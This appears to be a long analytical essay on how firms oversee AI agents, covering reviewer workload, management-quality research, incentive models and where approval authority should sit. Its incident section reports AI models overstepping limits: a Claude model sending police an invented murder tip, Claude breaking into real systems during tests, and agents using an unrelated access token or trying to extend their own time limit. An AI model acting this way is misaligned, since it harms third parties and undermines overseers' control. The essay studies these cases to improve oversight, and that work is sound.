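Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the detection rate changes as one person oversees more agents, although Zhu and Cai have called for experiments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend sharing long-running tasks among several people but don't suggest a ratio.

Suppose each agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs a three-minute decision from a reviewer. One reviewer could serve at most ten agents, and only if their requests never overlapped and she never rested. If she also needs two minutes before each decision to recall what the agent was doing, the limit falls to about six.

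Agents don't take turns, so she would fall behind before reaching that limit. A standard formula for queues in which requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time is:

average wait = average decision time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of her time that the requests take up. With five-minute decisions, a request waits five minutes on average when she is busy half the time, 20 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, and 45 minutes at 90%. The formula overstates the wait somewhat if a blocked agent sends nothing new until she answers. A payment due on Friday can easily wait 45 minutes, but an agent halfway through changing a customer database may be holding up other people, who will press her to approve the change quickly. A firm that schedules reviewers to be busy every minute therefore pushes them to rush.

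### Rest, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, rotation between kinds of work, and regular practice without AI. They present these as ideas from research on automation and ask other researchers to test them on agents. Most would probably do some good, but each has a drawback the firm should plan for.

Rotation relieves boredom, but a reviewer who moves to a different group of suppliers every week won't learn that one of them always invoices in two parts. Firms would lose less of this knowledge if they moved reviewers every few months, or let them alternate between reviewing payments and preparing them.

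Preparing payments by hand keeps Anna in practice but takes time from review. If she spends two of her 20 weekly hours on it, she can properly check 180 payments instead of 200. She can recover some of the loss by choosing payments that the agent has also prepared, working from the original invoices, and comparing the two versions only when she has finished. At ten minutes each, she can prepare 12 payments a week this way, and each also gets an unusually independent check.

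Protected time matters most in busy periods. Passi and Singh say that firms should recognise oversight as part of the job instead of adding it informally to a full workload. If closing the monthly accounts takes ten of Anna's 20 hours, she can check only 100 payments properly. Her manager then has to find another reviewer, delay some payments or record that the firm released more of them unchecked. Otherwise Anna will probably skim the payments to get through them all.

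Mitchell and colleagues advise against choosing a reviewer who benefits from approving the agent's work. For example, a purchasing manager whose target is to pay suppliers on time knows the suppliers well, but has a reason to let doubtful payments through.

### When nobody notices for months

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic AI model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the task of making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police gave this timeline in a statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and called the delay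 "unacceptable".

The recipients hadn't noticed either. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. Sorting it as spam limited the harm but didn't alert anyone to what the model was doing.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The one-day disagreement over this date matters little because discovery took eight times as long as notification. Even an immediate phone call to the police would have removed only nine days of the delay.

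Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, at least six months earlier.

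Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per record, human review would have taken about 75 people a full year. The company reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. It discovered the police tip 19 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the tip and similar cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

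A firm can estimate how long its own audits would take to find a new fault. For a random sample, the average number of weeks until the first catch is:

1 ÷ (bad items per week × share sampled × detection rate)

Suppose Anna's agent starts sending two low-risk payments a week to the wrong account. If each week she checks the 180 riskiest payments and 20 random ones from the other 820, she will take about 23 weeks on average to catch one of these errors, and by then about 46 payments will have gone to the wrong account. If she checks the 100 riskiest and 100 random ones from the other 900, she will take about five weeks, and about ten payments will have gone to the wrong account. However, she will no longer be certain to check 80 of the riskier payments.

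## What management quality predicts

A firm finds a new fault in an agent within weeks only if somebody draws the sample, reads the results and acts on them every week, even when the accounts are due. Some firms keep up routines like this in everything they do, and economists have scored firms on this for about 20 years. Two large studies from 2026 connect the scores to which firms and workers use AI, but they don't measure how well anyone checks it, so they can't show whether firms with high scores also have high detection rates.

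### How researchers score management

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed the best-known method for scoring management, which became the World Management Survey. In 2007 they published results for 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. A trained interviewer phones a plant manager, asks open questions and scores each answer from 1 to 5. One question is about how the plant handles production problems. A plant gets a 1 if it changes nothing after a problem, and a 5 if exposing problems is part of everyone's job and solving them is routine. The managers don't know that the interviewer is scoring them, and the interviewer doesn't know how well the firm is performing.

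Interviews are expensive, so national statistics offices send out questionnaires with fixed answers. The US Census Bureau surveys manufacturing plants, and Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar survey across most industries. A manager might have to say whether staff only fixed the last production problem, also took steps to stop it happening again, or had a process for anticipating such problems. Other questions cover how many performance indicators the firm tracks, who knows about its targets, what promotions depend on and how quickly managers deal with poor performance. Managers can more easily give a flattering answer on a form than to an interviewer who asks for examples.

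The UK score runs from 0 to 1 and has four parts. A firm could score well on all four without having a good answer to any question in the right-hand column.

| Part of the UK score | What it measures | What it leaves open about an agent's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | Whether the firm looks for the causes of problems or only reacts to them | Does anyone find out why the agent made an error? |
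| Performance indicators | How many the firm tracks, and how often managers and staff look at them | Is the detection rate one of them? |
| Targets | How the firm sets goals, communicates them and links them to rewards | Do reviewers have targets for speed or for catching errors? |
| Employment practices | Promotion, training and the handling of poor performance | Does the firm train reviewers and test their skill? |

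### The UK study of AI adoption

*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) linked firms' management scores from 2020 to their answers about AI in a 2023 survey. The survey went to more than 53,000 businesses with at least ten employees, and 27% responded. It excluded agriculture, financial services and the public sector.

The main analysis covers 1,292 firms that either used AI in their processes or said that AI was applicable to their business but that they had neither tested nor used it. Coyle and colleagues left out firms that were still testing AI and those that considered it irrelevant, which made up half of the linked sample. As a result, about a third of the firms they compared used AI, although ONS puts the national figure for 2023 at 9%.

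Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, a score of 1 instead of 0 went with a 26-point higher chance of using AI. Real firms differ much less than that. One standard deviation of the score, a typical gap between firms, is 0.163, which gives:

0.163 × 26.3 = 4.3 percentage points

Better-managed firms are somewhat more likely to adopt AI, but a firm's management score doesn't reliably predict whether it does. The score and the other characteristics together explain only about 2% of the variation in which firms use AI.

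Coyle and colleagues also used matching, comparing each firm in the top half of the scores with lower-scoring firms similar in size, age, industry, region and productivity. The top-half firms were between 5.3 and 10.2 percentage points more likely to use AI, depending on the matching method. Two of the four estimates are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Matching also can't account for factors the survey doesn't record. For example, an ambitious new director might both improve a firm's routines and buy AI.

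The 2020 scores predate ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have raised them. But some firms may already have been using older kinds of AI in 2020, and the survey had no questions about AI until 2023.

### Which practices went with adoption

The table shows how much AI use differed between the lowest and highest possible scores on each part. The last column comes from a larger sample of 3,698 firms, for which Coyle and colleagues measured both scores and AI use in 2023.

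| Part of the score | Average score, 2020 | Difference in AI use, 2020 scores | Difference in AI use, 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | 0.87 | 9.6 points (not significant) | 24.7 points |
| Performance indicators | 0.49 | 21.9 points | 20.0 points |
| Targets | 0.55 | 16.5 points | 18.4 points |
| Employment practices | 0.67 | 8.3 points (not significant) | 2.8 points (not significant) |

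Coyle and colleagues conclude that monitoring practices, meaning performance indicators and targets, matter most. The 2020 scores support this, more strongly for targets than for indicators. Once they account for how many kinds of data analysis a firm does, the estimate for targets falls to 13.6 points but remains statistically significant, while the estimate for indicators falls to 13.7 points and does not. The link with indicators may partly arise because firms that track a lot of numbers already have the data that AI needs.

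Continuous improvement is the part closest to good oversight, because it includes looking for the causes of problems. Its link with adoption is weak in the 2020 scores but the strongest of the four in the 2023 scores. Coyle and colleagues suggest that adopting AI may itself have improved some practices by 2023. The average firm scored 0.87 in 2020, which left little difference between firms to measure and may partly explain that year's weak link. The weak 2020 result therefore doesn't show that tracing causes is unimportant, even for adoption.

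Coyle and colleagues also mention a less flattering possibility, that monitoring matters because firms that already watch their staff closely want AI to help them do it. Such a firm might know to the second how long Anna spends on each payment but not how many errors she misses.

Coyle and colleagues found one link between AI use and how firms divide up decisions. Among 574 firms with several sites, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. Centralised hiring and investment showed no clear link. Coyle and colleagues call the product finding tentative, since firms with very different sites, such as franchises, might both delegate more and experiment more. The finding also concerns the authority to launch products, which is very different from the authority to stop an AI agent's payment.

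### Whether the link is special to AI

Coyle and colleagues found that the link between management scores and the use of AI was more than twice as strong as the link with cloud computing. They found no significant link with the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment. They suggest that AI may depend more on good management because it needs continuous monitoring and adjustment, and because people have to interpret what it produces.

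The contrast with software is weaker than it looks. Among firms that had adopted specialised software or considered it applicable but untried, about 93% already used it, which left little variation for management quality to explain. When Coyle and colleagues counted firms that called a technology inapplicable as non-users, the difference in use between the lowest and highest possible management scores was 29.9 points for software and 20.6 for AI. Use of specialised equipment was also clearly linked to management scores. Counting these firms can be justified because a well-run firm may be better at noticing that a technology applies to it.

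Similarly, ONS found in the full 2023 survey that firms with higher management scores made more use of all five technologies. It predicts that, for an otherwise average firm, AI use rises from 2% at the 10th percentile of management scores to 10% at the 90th, while software use rises from 48% to 70%.

Robotics is the more convincing contrast. Only about 40% of the firms in the comparable robotics sample used robots, so adoption could have varied widely with management quality, but the main analysis found no such relationship. Even so, robots and AI differ in many ways besides how much supervision they need.

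Among firms that planned in 2023 to adopt AI the following year, the ONS found that 48% of those in the top tenth for management did so, compared with 17% in the second-lowest tenth. Plans to check AI, such as rechecking 20 random payments a week, are also easy to announce and then drop. Firms that carry out their plans to adopt AI may be better at carrying out their plans to check it, but this is a guess by analogy.

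### What workers report about their employers

For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers instead of firms, reaching roughly 3,000 people in each of seven countries in January and February 2026: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. To measure personnel management, they asked employees how far they agreed that their employer links rewards to individual performance, promotes people for performance instead of length of service, and acts when someone consistently performs poorly.

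An increase of one standard deviation in this index went with a 9.6-point higher rate of generative AI use at work. This isn't directly comparable with the 4.3 points in the UK study, because it describes individual workers and the UK figure describes firms. The same people reported on both their employer and their own AI use, so an enthusiastic employee could push up both answers.

The link between rewarding performance and AI use disappeared once Bick and colleagues accounted for whether employers encouraged AI use, provided AI tools and offered training. Of these three, encouragement was the most strongly linked to AI use. Among workers who received neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. So firms that reward performance seem to have more AI users mainly because they promote AI and pay for it.

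Both studies would count a firm as an adopter if all its staff used an agent and nobody checked the agent's work. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that they observe which firms adopt AI but not how effectively those firms use it. Encouragement might even make checking harder. If Anna's employer has spent a year urging everyone to use AI, she may hesitate to be the one who keeps stopping the agent.

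### How adopting AI can weaken good routines

A firm that is well managed when it buys an agent may not stay that way. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants and found that those with structured production management were more likely to use AI in 2021, much as in Britain. But in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that productivity initially fell after plants began using AI, especially at older plants, which also gave up some of their structured practices.

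This retreat explains roughly half of the older plants' productivity losses, according to the December 2025 version of that study. In the April draft, McElheran and colleagues put the share at about a third and named the practices that older firms struggled to keep up, including monitoring performance indicators and production targets. McElheran told MIT Sloan that old firms saw "declines in the use of structured management practices" after adopting AI.

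The plants lost productivity when they dropped the old routines, which suggests that AI had not made those routines unnecessary. A more worrying possibility is that the people who ran the weekly meetings were busy installing the new system. If the same thing happened in Anna's department, the manager might cancel the monthly review of payment errors just as the agent started work, because everyone was learning the new software.

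The estimate changed from a third to a half, so both figures are probably rough. The survey also covers 2021, when industrial AI mostly meant uses such as machine vision and sales forecasting, and the outcome measured is productivity, not oversight. Still, a firm that relies on its existing routines to supervise an agent should check after six months that people still follow them.

### Why good routines could help review

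Well-managed firms may well oversee agents better, because they already record faults and trace their causes. McElheran and colleagues describe a study by Levitt and colleagues of an American car plant where workers wrote production problems on whiteboards. Managers collected these notes and used them to change the process for everyone who did the same job.

Anna's department could use the same routine. Suppose she notices that the agent has copied last month's amount for an electricity bill. She corrects the payment and records the cause. When a second reviewer records the same cause, the agent's owner changes its instructions to make it open the current invoice every time. In a department without this routine, both reviewers might correct the same mistake every month for a year, each thinking it was a one-off.

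These routines help give reviewers the information and authority they need. They don't guarantee that anyone has enough time to check, and a department can trace the causes of only the errors it finds.

### Why strong targets could harm review

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model predicts the opposite. In the model, an employee divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If the employer rewards only what it can measure, she will shift her effort to those tasks and neglect the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

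Suppose Anna gets a bonus of 10 cents for every payment she clears in the 20 hours a week from the earlier example.

| How Anna uses her 20 hours | Payments reviewed | Anna's bonus | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims every payment | 1,000 | €100 | €5,000 |
| Properly checks the largest fifth | 200 | €20 | €14,400 |

Skimming earns her €80 more and costs her employer €9,400 more. The bonus is the only part of her pay that depends on how she works, though it looks harmless because it is so small.

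Two remedies follow from Holmström and Milgrom's model. The firm could drop the bonus and pay Anna a plain salary, which can be the better choice when an employer can't measure an important part of the job. Or it could plant errors to measure the neglected part and pay her for the ones she catches.

Management surveys can't easily distinguish a firm with this problem from one without it. A firm generally scores higher if it tracks more indicators, tells staff about its targets and rewards people who meet them. A department that tracks payments cleared per hour, displays the figure on a screen and pays bonuses for it would score well on all three. The questions in Bick and colleagues' survey are even less relevant to oversight, because they cover rewards and poor performance but not how the firm deals with errors.

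The two predictions are compatible because the same firm can be excellent at tracing the causes of the errors it finds while giving its reviewers strong incentives not to find them. An overall management score adds these practices together, so its link with the detection rate could be positive, negative or negligible, depending on what firms measure. I expect the link to be positive on average, because routines for finding causes are useful almost everywhere and a bad target is fairly easy to change.

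 The published evidence on adoption can't confirm that guess.

### What a factory trial and hospitals add

The best evidence that management practices cause better work comes from Indian textile plants. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues randomly chose 14 plants to receive five months of free help from consultants, while six comparison plants received only a month of diagnosis. Among other changes, the consultants got plants to record quality defects by type every day, analyse them and act on the results.

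Productivity in the trial rose by 17% in the first year, partly because quality improved. McElheran and colleagues restate this result as a rise of about 60% for each standard deviation of the management score, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures a change in management. The trial was small, but because the researchers chose the plants at random, its result is much harder to attribute to other causes than the link between management and AI adoption.

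Part of this should carry over to agents. Recording errors by type and looking for patterns makes as much sense for payments as for cloth. But a plant can reduce defects by preventing them, without its inspectors getting better at spotting them. Likewise, fewer errors in Anna's department would not necessarily mean that people there had become better at spotting them.

Suppose better routines cut the agent's errors from 20 a week to 12. If Anna still catches half of them, she misses 6 instead of 10. But under the earlier pay model, with a pay rate of 25, her detection rate falls from 50% to 25 × 1.2% = 30%, and she misses 8.4. The firm still has fewer missed errors than before, although its review has become worse. A study that found fewer AI incidents at well-managed firms would therefore not show that their reviewers caught a larger share of errors.

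When researchers returned to the Indian plants about nine years later, those that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, because managers had left and directors lacked time. A firm's review routine could fade for the same reasons, especially if one enthusiastic manager set it up.

Evidence about safety comes from English public hospitals, where Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) used interviews to measure management quality for *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*. To isolate the effect of competition, they used the fact that governments rarely close hospitals where they expect a tight election, which leaves those areas with more hospitals. They estimate that one additional rival hospital raised management quality by 0.4 standard deviations and heart attack survival by 9.7%. Competition could also have saved lives in other ways, so better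 management may not explain the whole increase in survival.

Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform in Chile under which public hospitals recruited chief executives competitively and paid them better. Hospital deaths fell by 8%. The result is stronger evidence that the people in charge affect safety, but it concerns who runs a hospital more than which routines the hospital follows.

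Patient deaths are closer than productivity to the harm that oversight should prevent, and hospitals, like firms that deploy AI agents, depend on skilled people noticing problems in time. But better management can also save patients through faster treatment, better staffing or cleaner wards, none of which involves catching someone else's mistake. Hospitals also know when a patient has died, whereas Anna's employer may never find out that it paid a supplier twice, so its managers have less to learn from unless they look for errors.

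### How to test the two predictions

Researchers could measure the link between management quality and oversight directly by running the same planted-error test in firms with high and low management scores. If each firm plants 100 errors and detection rates vary between firms with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 40 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

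Researchers would also need to record whether reviewers had speed targets. If the multitask argument is right, firms with high management scores should catch more errors than firms with low scores when reviewers have no speed targets, and this advantage should be smaller or absent when they do. Detecting a 10-point difference between the advantages with and without speed targets would take about 310 firms in total. That is a large study, but ONS already collects management scores from thousands of businesses, so researchers would mainly have to persuade some of them to let outsiders plant errors and count how many their reviewers catch.

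## Where in the firm the power to approve and stop an agent sits

Even a firm with excellent routines has to decide who may approve an agent's work and who may stop it. It could let Anna, her branch manager, or a control team at headquarters that has never dealt with the suppliers release payments. The choice determines whether whoever releases payments has the information to find an error, and affects whether they have a reason to look for one.

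### Why a well-informed subordinate ends up deciding

Economists modelled this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. The superior has formal authority, so she may overrule the subordinate. Real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, depends on who knows which project is best.

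The superior gains B if her favourite project goes ahead. She chooses E, the chance that she finds out which project that is, and finding out costs her g(E). The subordinate finds out with probability e (in the earlier pay model, e meant the reviewer's effort) and proposes the project he likes best. On average, his favourite is worth αB to her, so α measures how far their interests agree. If she knows the answer, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse. Her expected payoff is:

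EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

She investigates until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The table uses B = 1, α = 0.9 and g(E) = E²/2.

| Chance that the subordinate knows (e) | Superior's effort (E) | Share of decisions where she approves his proposal blindly | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 23% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 58% | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 81% | 0.87 |

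The superior has the same formal rights in every row, but in the last row her subordinate effectively makes four out of five decisions. The superior is also better off in that row. Her rubber-stamping is a sensible response to a subordinate who is usually right. It doesn't come from a badly designed bonus, because she receives the whole gain from a good decision.

It stops being sensible when a bad proposal can do serious damage. In the table, the one proposal in ten that doesn't suit the superior is worth nothing to her. If it loses her 5 units instead, the average value of his proposals falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and her best effort in the last row rises from 0.15 to 0.62. If it loses her 10, the average is negative and she should refuse anything she hasn't checked. Payments are like this, because most errors take a phone call or two to fix, but a rare one sends €50,000 to a fraudster.

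Aghion and Tirole point out that even an uninformed superior can use her formal authority to demand evidence that rules out the disastrous option. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify herself. Anna could refuse every payment to a new bank account until the file contains a recording of a call to the supplier, made to a number the firm already had. A note from the agent saying it has "verified the account" wouldn't count.

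They also show that a superior investigates less when a decision is urgent. They suggest, but do not formally show, that a subordinate might submit a proposal late if the superior would dislike it, which would make lateness a warning sign. Anna will probably give less attention than usual to a payment request that arrives at ten to five on a Friday, even though it deserves more.

### Where an AI agent differs from a subordinate

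An agent that has read every invoice fits the subordinate's role well. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the 1997 model to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Consistent with the formula, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

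The comparison is weaker when it comes to motivation. A human subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to inform himself. If he gains b from getting his way, he chooses his effort so that:

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms do best to overload managers somewhat, because employees have more reason to show initiative when their boss has no time to interfere. This argument doesn't apply to people who review AI agents. An agent has no career to advance, and it reads an invoice just as thoroughly however often a reviewer overrules it. Checking agents more takes the reviewer's time and causes some delay, but it doesn't reduce the agents' effort.

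A firm also has to estimate how well an agent's choices match its interests, whereas the superior in the model knows α. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that most present-day agents probably have no hidden goals, but that misalignment can still appear in undesirable ways, and that agents working for other organisations may have objectives the firm doesn't know. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence accumulates, instead of fixing it in advance. This is reasonable, but the evidence has to come from cases that somebody checks. If Anna's effort drops to 0.15, she finds out in only about one case in seven whether the agent was right, just when the firm is tempted to give the agent more freedom because of its good record.

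*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent has no interest in gaining authority for its own sake, so power moves to whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. The claim about the agent is a little too reassuring, because an agent can exceed its authority without seeking authority for its own sake. The PocketOS agent did so when it used an access token from an unrelated file, as did Sakana AI's research agent when it tried to extend its own time limit.

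The claim about people is more useful because firms can easily overlook it. Suppose an engineer raises the agent's limit for paying without approval from €1,000 to €5,000. Anna's job description stays the same, but she no longer sees most of the payments. The engineer has changed the firm's financial controls, perhaps while trying to clear a backlog.

Aghion and Tirole suggest ways to find out who has real authority, such as counting how often superiors overrule their staff or noticing whom people in the organisation try to win over. If branch managers used to phone Anna when they wanted a payment hurried through and now phone the engineer, real authority has moved to the engineer.

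### Knowledge hierarchies

The 1997 model explains who controls a decision when two people want different things. Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies leaves conflict aside and asks who should learn what. Ordinary workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones to a specialist, which saves everyone else from learning them. Workers should keep learning until one more kind of problem costs as much to learn as it saves in specialist time:

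a = h × f × m

Here a is the cost of learning, h is the specialist time each question takes, f is how often the next problem comes up, and m is the cost of the specialist's time. Suppose a = 0.2, h = 0.2 and m = 2, and f falls in a straight line from 2 for the most common problem to 0 for the rarest. Workers then pass about 6% of problems upwards. That share falls to less than 2% if the cost of learning halves, and rises to 25% if the cost of asking halves.

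So decisions should move down the hierarchy when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, and up when communication becomes easier. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They compared the answers with data on each firm's software.

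Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems make knowledge easier to get by putting a firm's orders, stocks, production and finances into one database. Plant managers in firms with ERP had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy. Intranets make communication easier, and plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations less autonomy in firms that used them. Factory-floor workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing, but intranets made no clear difference to their autonomy.

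Firms that already trust their managers might also be more inclined to adopt ERP, so Bloom and colleagues looked for a cause of adoption unrelated to trust. They used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP supplier SAP has its headquarters, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt. This approach also linked ERP to more autonomy. But the estimate for SAP's own system was imprecise, at 1.77 standard deviations with a standard error of 1.03, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

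An AI agent can shift decisions from headquarters to the branches, or from the branches to headquarters. A branch employee who can ask the agent how to treat a Portuguese tax invoice no longer has to ask headquarters. But if the agent records every branch's payments in the same format and summarises them each morning, headquarters can make decisions that it used to leave to the branches. Headquarters can also change the instructions for all the branches' agents in one afternoon.

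Bloom and colleagues considered a third possibility, automation, in which a machine takes over routine tasks and leaves the worker with fewer decisions of any kind. They found little sign of it with ERP, but an agent that prepares payments is much closer to automation. It makes decisions that the branch used to make, and the people who configure it may be at headquarters. Real authority would probably shift towards the centre, even in a firm whose managers consider it decentralised. This is an inference from data on factory software in 2006, and the study did not measure oversight.

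Garicano's hierarchy also relies on workers recognising which problems they can't solve. A clerk baffled by an invoice asks for help, but an agent may prepare the wrong payment without any sign of doubt, and then nobody passes the problem up. Agarwal and colleagues found that Moehring's policy of sending people only the uncertain cases worked best. Also showing them the AI's prediction added almost nothing, though the experiment concerned predictions rather than actions.

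### How firms say they divide decisions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, describes current practice based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave the answer open, and by the risk of getting them wrong. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents.

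| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a process owner watches for patterns | Choosing customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People try out ideas with AI and monitor the results | Writing campaign content |
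| Strategic | High | High | People decide, with analysis from AI | Managing power use across the network |

Anna's payments count as consequential under this scheme because the right answer is usually clear and a mistake can be expensive. She would handle exceptions rather than approve each payment, and someone would be accountable for the risk and have the authority to change the agent.

One NZ gives every agent a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader inside the AI team developed it and looked after it day to day. In the 1997 model's terms, the chief financial officer had formal authority and the finance leader probably had most of the real authority. MIT CISR reports that the arrangement reduced coordination work and sped up progress. But the person best placed to notice the agent's faults had also built it, so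 the firm would need someone else to test it.

The briefing is good evidence of how executives at nine companies think about decision rights, but it doesn't measure oversight. One NZ's agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, but the briefing gives no figure for how many of the answers are wrong or how many of those a person catches.

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Jonny Holmström (2026) gives the example, in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, of an agent that drafts replies to customers' billing questions. At first an employee reads and sends each reply. Then the firm adds a button that sends the draft with one click, and later it lets the agent close "routine" cases by itself. Each change looks like a small convenience, but by the end the agent is making commitments on the firm's behalf.

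Holmström proposes an internal record, which he calls a delegation contract, for each workflow. It specifies what the agent may do, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and pass the case to a person, and when the firm must renew the agent's permission. In the billing example, the agent would stop if records contradicted each other or a customer mentioned hardship. The firm would review the agent's authority when there was a new model or a change in billing policy. Holmström hasn't tested whether such records improve detection, but under one, the engineer who raises the payment limit would at least need someone's signature.

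Who gives that signature matters, because people with similar beliefs about AI give it very different amounts of freedom. For a Harvard Business School working paper published in June 2026, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, which averaged 16 employees. They asked the founders how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person, and how likely they would be to give the work to a person, to AI, or to a person working with AI. The average likelihood was 42% for a person alone, 39% for AI alone and 74% for the two together.

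Colaiacovo and Koning then randomly showed founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. The optimistic version raised founders' estimates of how often AI matches a skilled person by about 5 percentage points, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points, compared with the pessimistic version. But founders' beliefs about performance explained only a minority of the differences in what they would delegate. Even founders who thought AI could match a person on about half of inquiries disagreed sharply about letting it work alone.

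If branch managers vary as much as founders, a firm that leaves the choice to them will have the same agent closely supervised in one city and almost unsupervised in another. Some of that variation may be reasonable, because one branch's customers can be much less tolerant of mistakes than another's. The founders also answered a hypothetical question, and a preference for "a person working with AI" doesn't show whether the person would check anything.

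Founders who had built AI into their workflows were more likely than those who used it informally to report that employees brought them fewer problems, because staff could solve more with AI's help. Garicano's theory predicts this when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. The drawback for oversight is that a manager who hears about fewer problems has fewer chances to notice a bad answer.

### Three places to put review

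No published study seems to compare detection rates when review sits in different parts of a firm. Coyle and colleagues tentatively find that firms with decentralised product development use more AI, but that finding is about adoption rather than detection. Firms therefore have to decide where to put review mainly by reasoning about information and motive.

**The local team.** Branch staff know things that no database contains, such as that the pallets on an invoice never arrived, or that a supplier's owner has retired and his son now sends the bills. They can also act within minutes. But the branch may have asked for the agent, and its manager has to face suppliers whose money is late. Local staff also see only their own payments, so a fraudster who bills ten branches €900 each looks harmless to every branch. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms usually keep decisions central when a local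 choice could hurt other divisions, and an agent with access to a shared customer database is a clear case.

**A central control team** can be independent, with pay and promotion that don't depend on payments going out. It can compare branches, specialise in fraud and plant errors without warning anyone. But it lacks local knowledge, and its power can discourage the employees who have that knowledge. In the earlier formula, with b = 1 and the same cost curve, a branch employee's effort to find the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the central team's chance of knowing it rises from 20% to 60%. The branch may also withhold information. In the 1997 model, a subordinate does so when his interests differ enough from his superior's, in case she uses the information to overrule him. A branch that likes its agent has the same reason to keep quiet about the agent's mistakes if headquarters might switch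 it off.

A firm can split the power between local staff, who may stop the agent, and the centre, which sets the limits, audits the payments afterwards and tests the reviewers. Suppose 12 of the 20 weekly errors are the kind that local knowledge exposes, and the other 8 show up only when someone compares branches. Local reviewers catch 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second, while the central team catches 20% of the first and 70% of the second.

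| Who checks | Local errors caught (of 12) | Cross-branch errors caught (of 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local reviewer | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Central team | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Two local reviewers | 10.9 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| Local reviewer and central audit | 9.1 | 6.1 | 15.2 |

These invented figures assume that each checker works equally hard no matter who else is checking. That is less realistic for two local reviewers than for a local reviewer and a central audit. In the earlier model of two reviewers on accuracy pay, each one's incentive shrinks in proportion to her colleague's detection rate, so a second local reviewer would remove 70% of Anna's incentive to look for local errors, while a central audit would remove only 20%. People who look for different things have less reason to rely on each other. Citigroup's $81 trillion error fits this pattern, since the employee who found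 it was looking at account balances.

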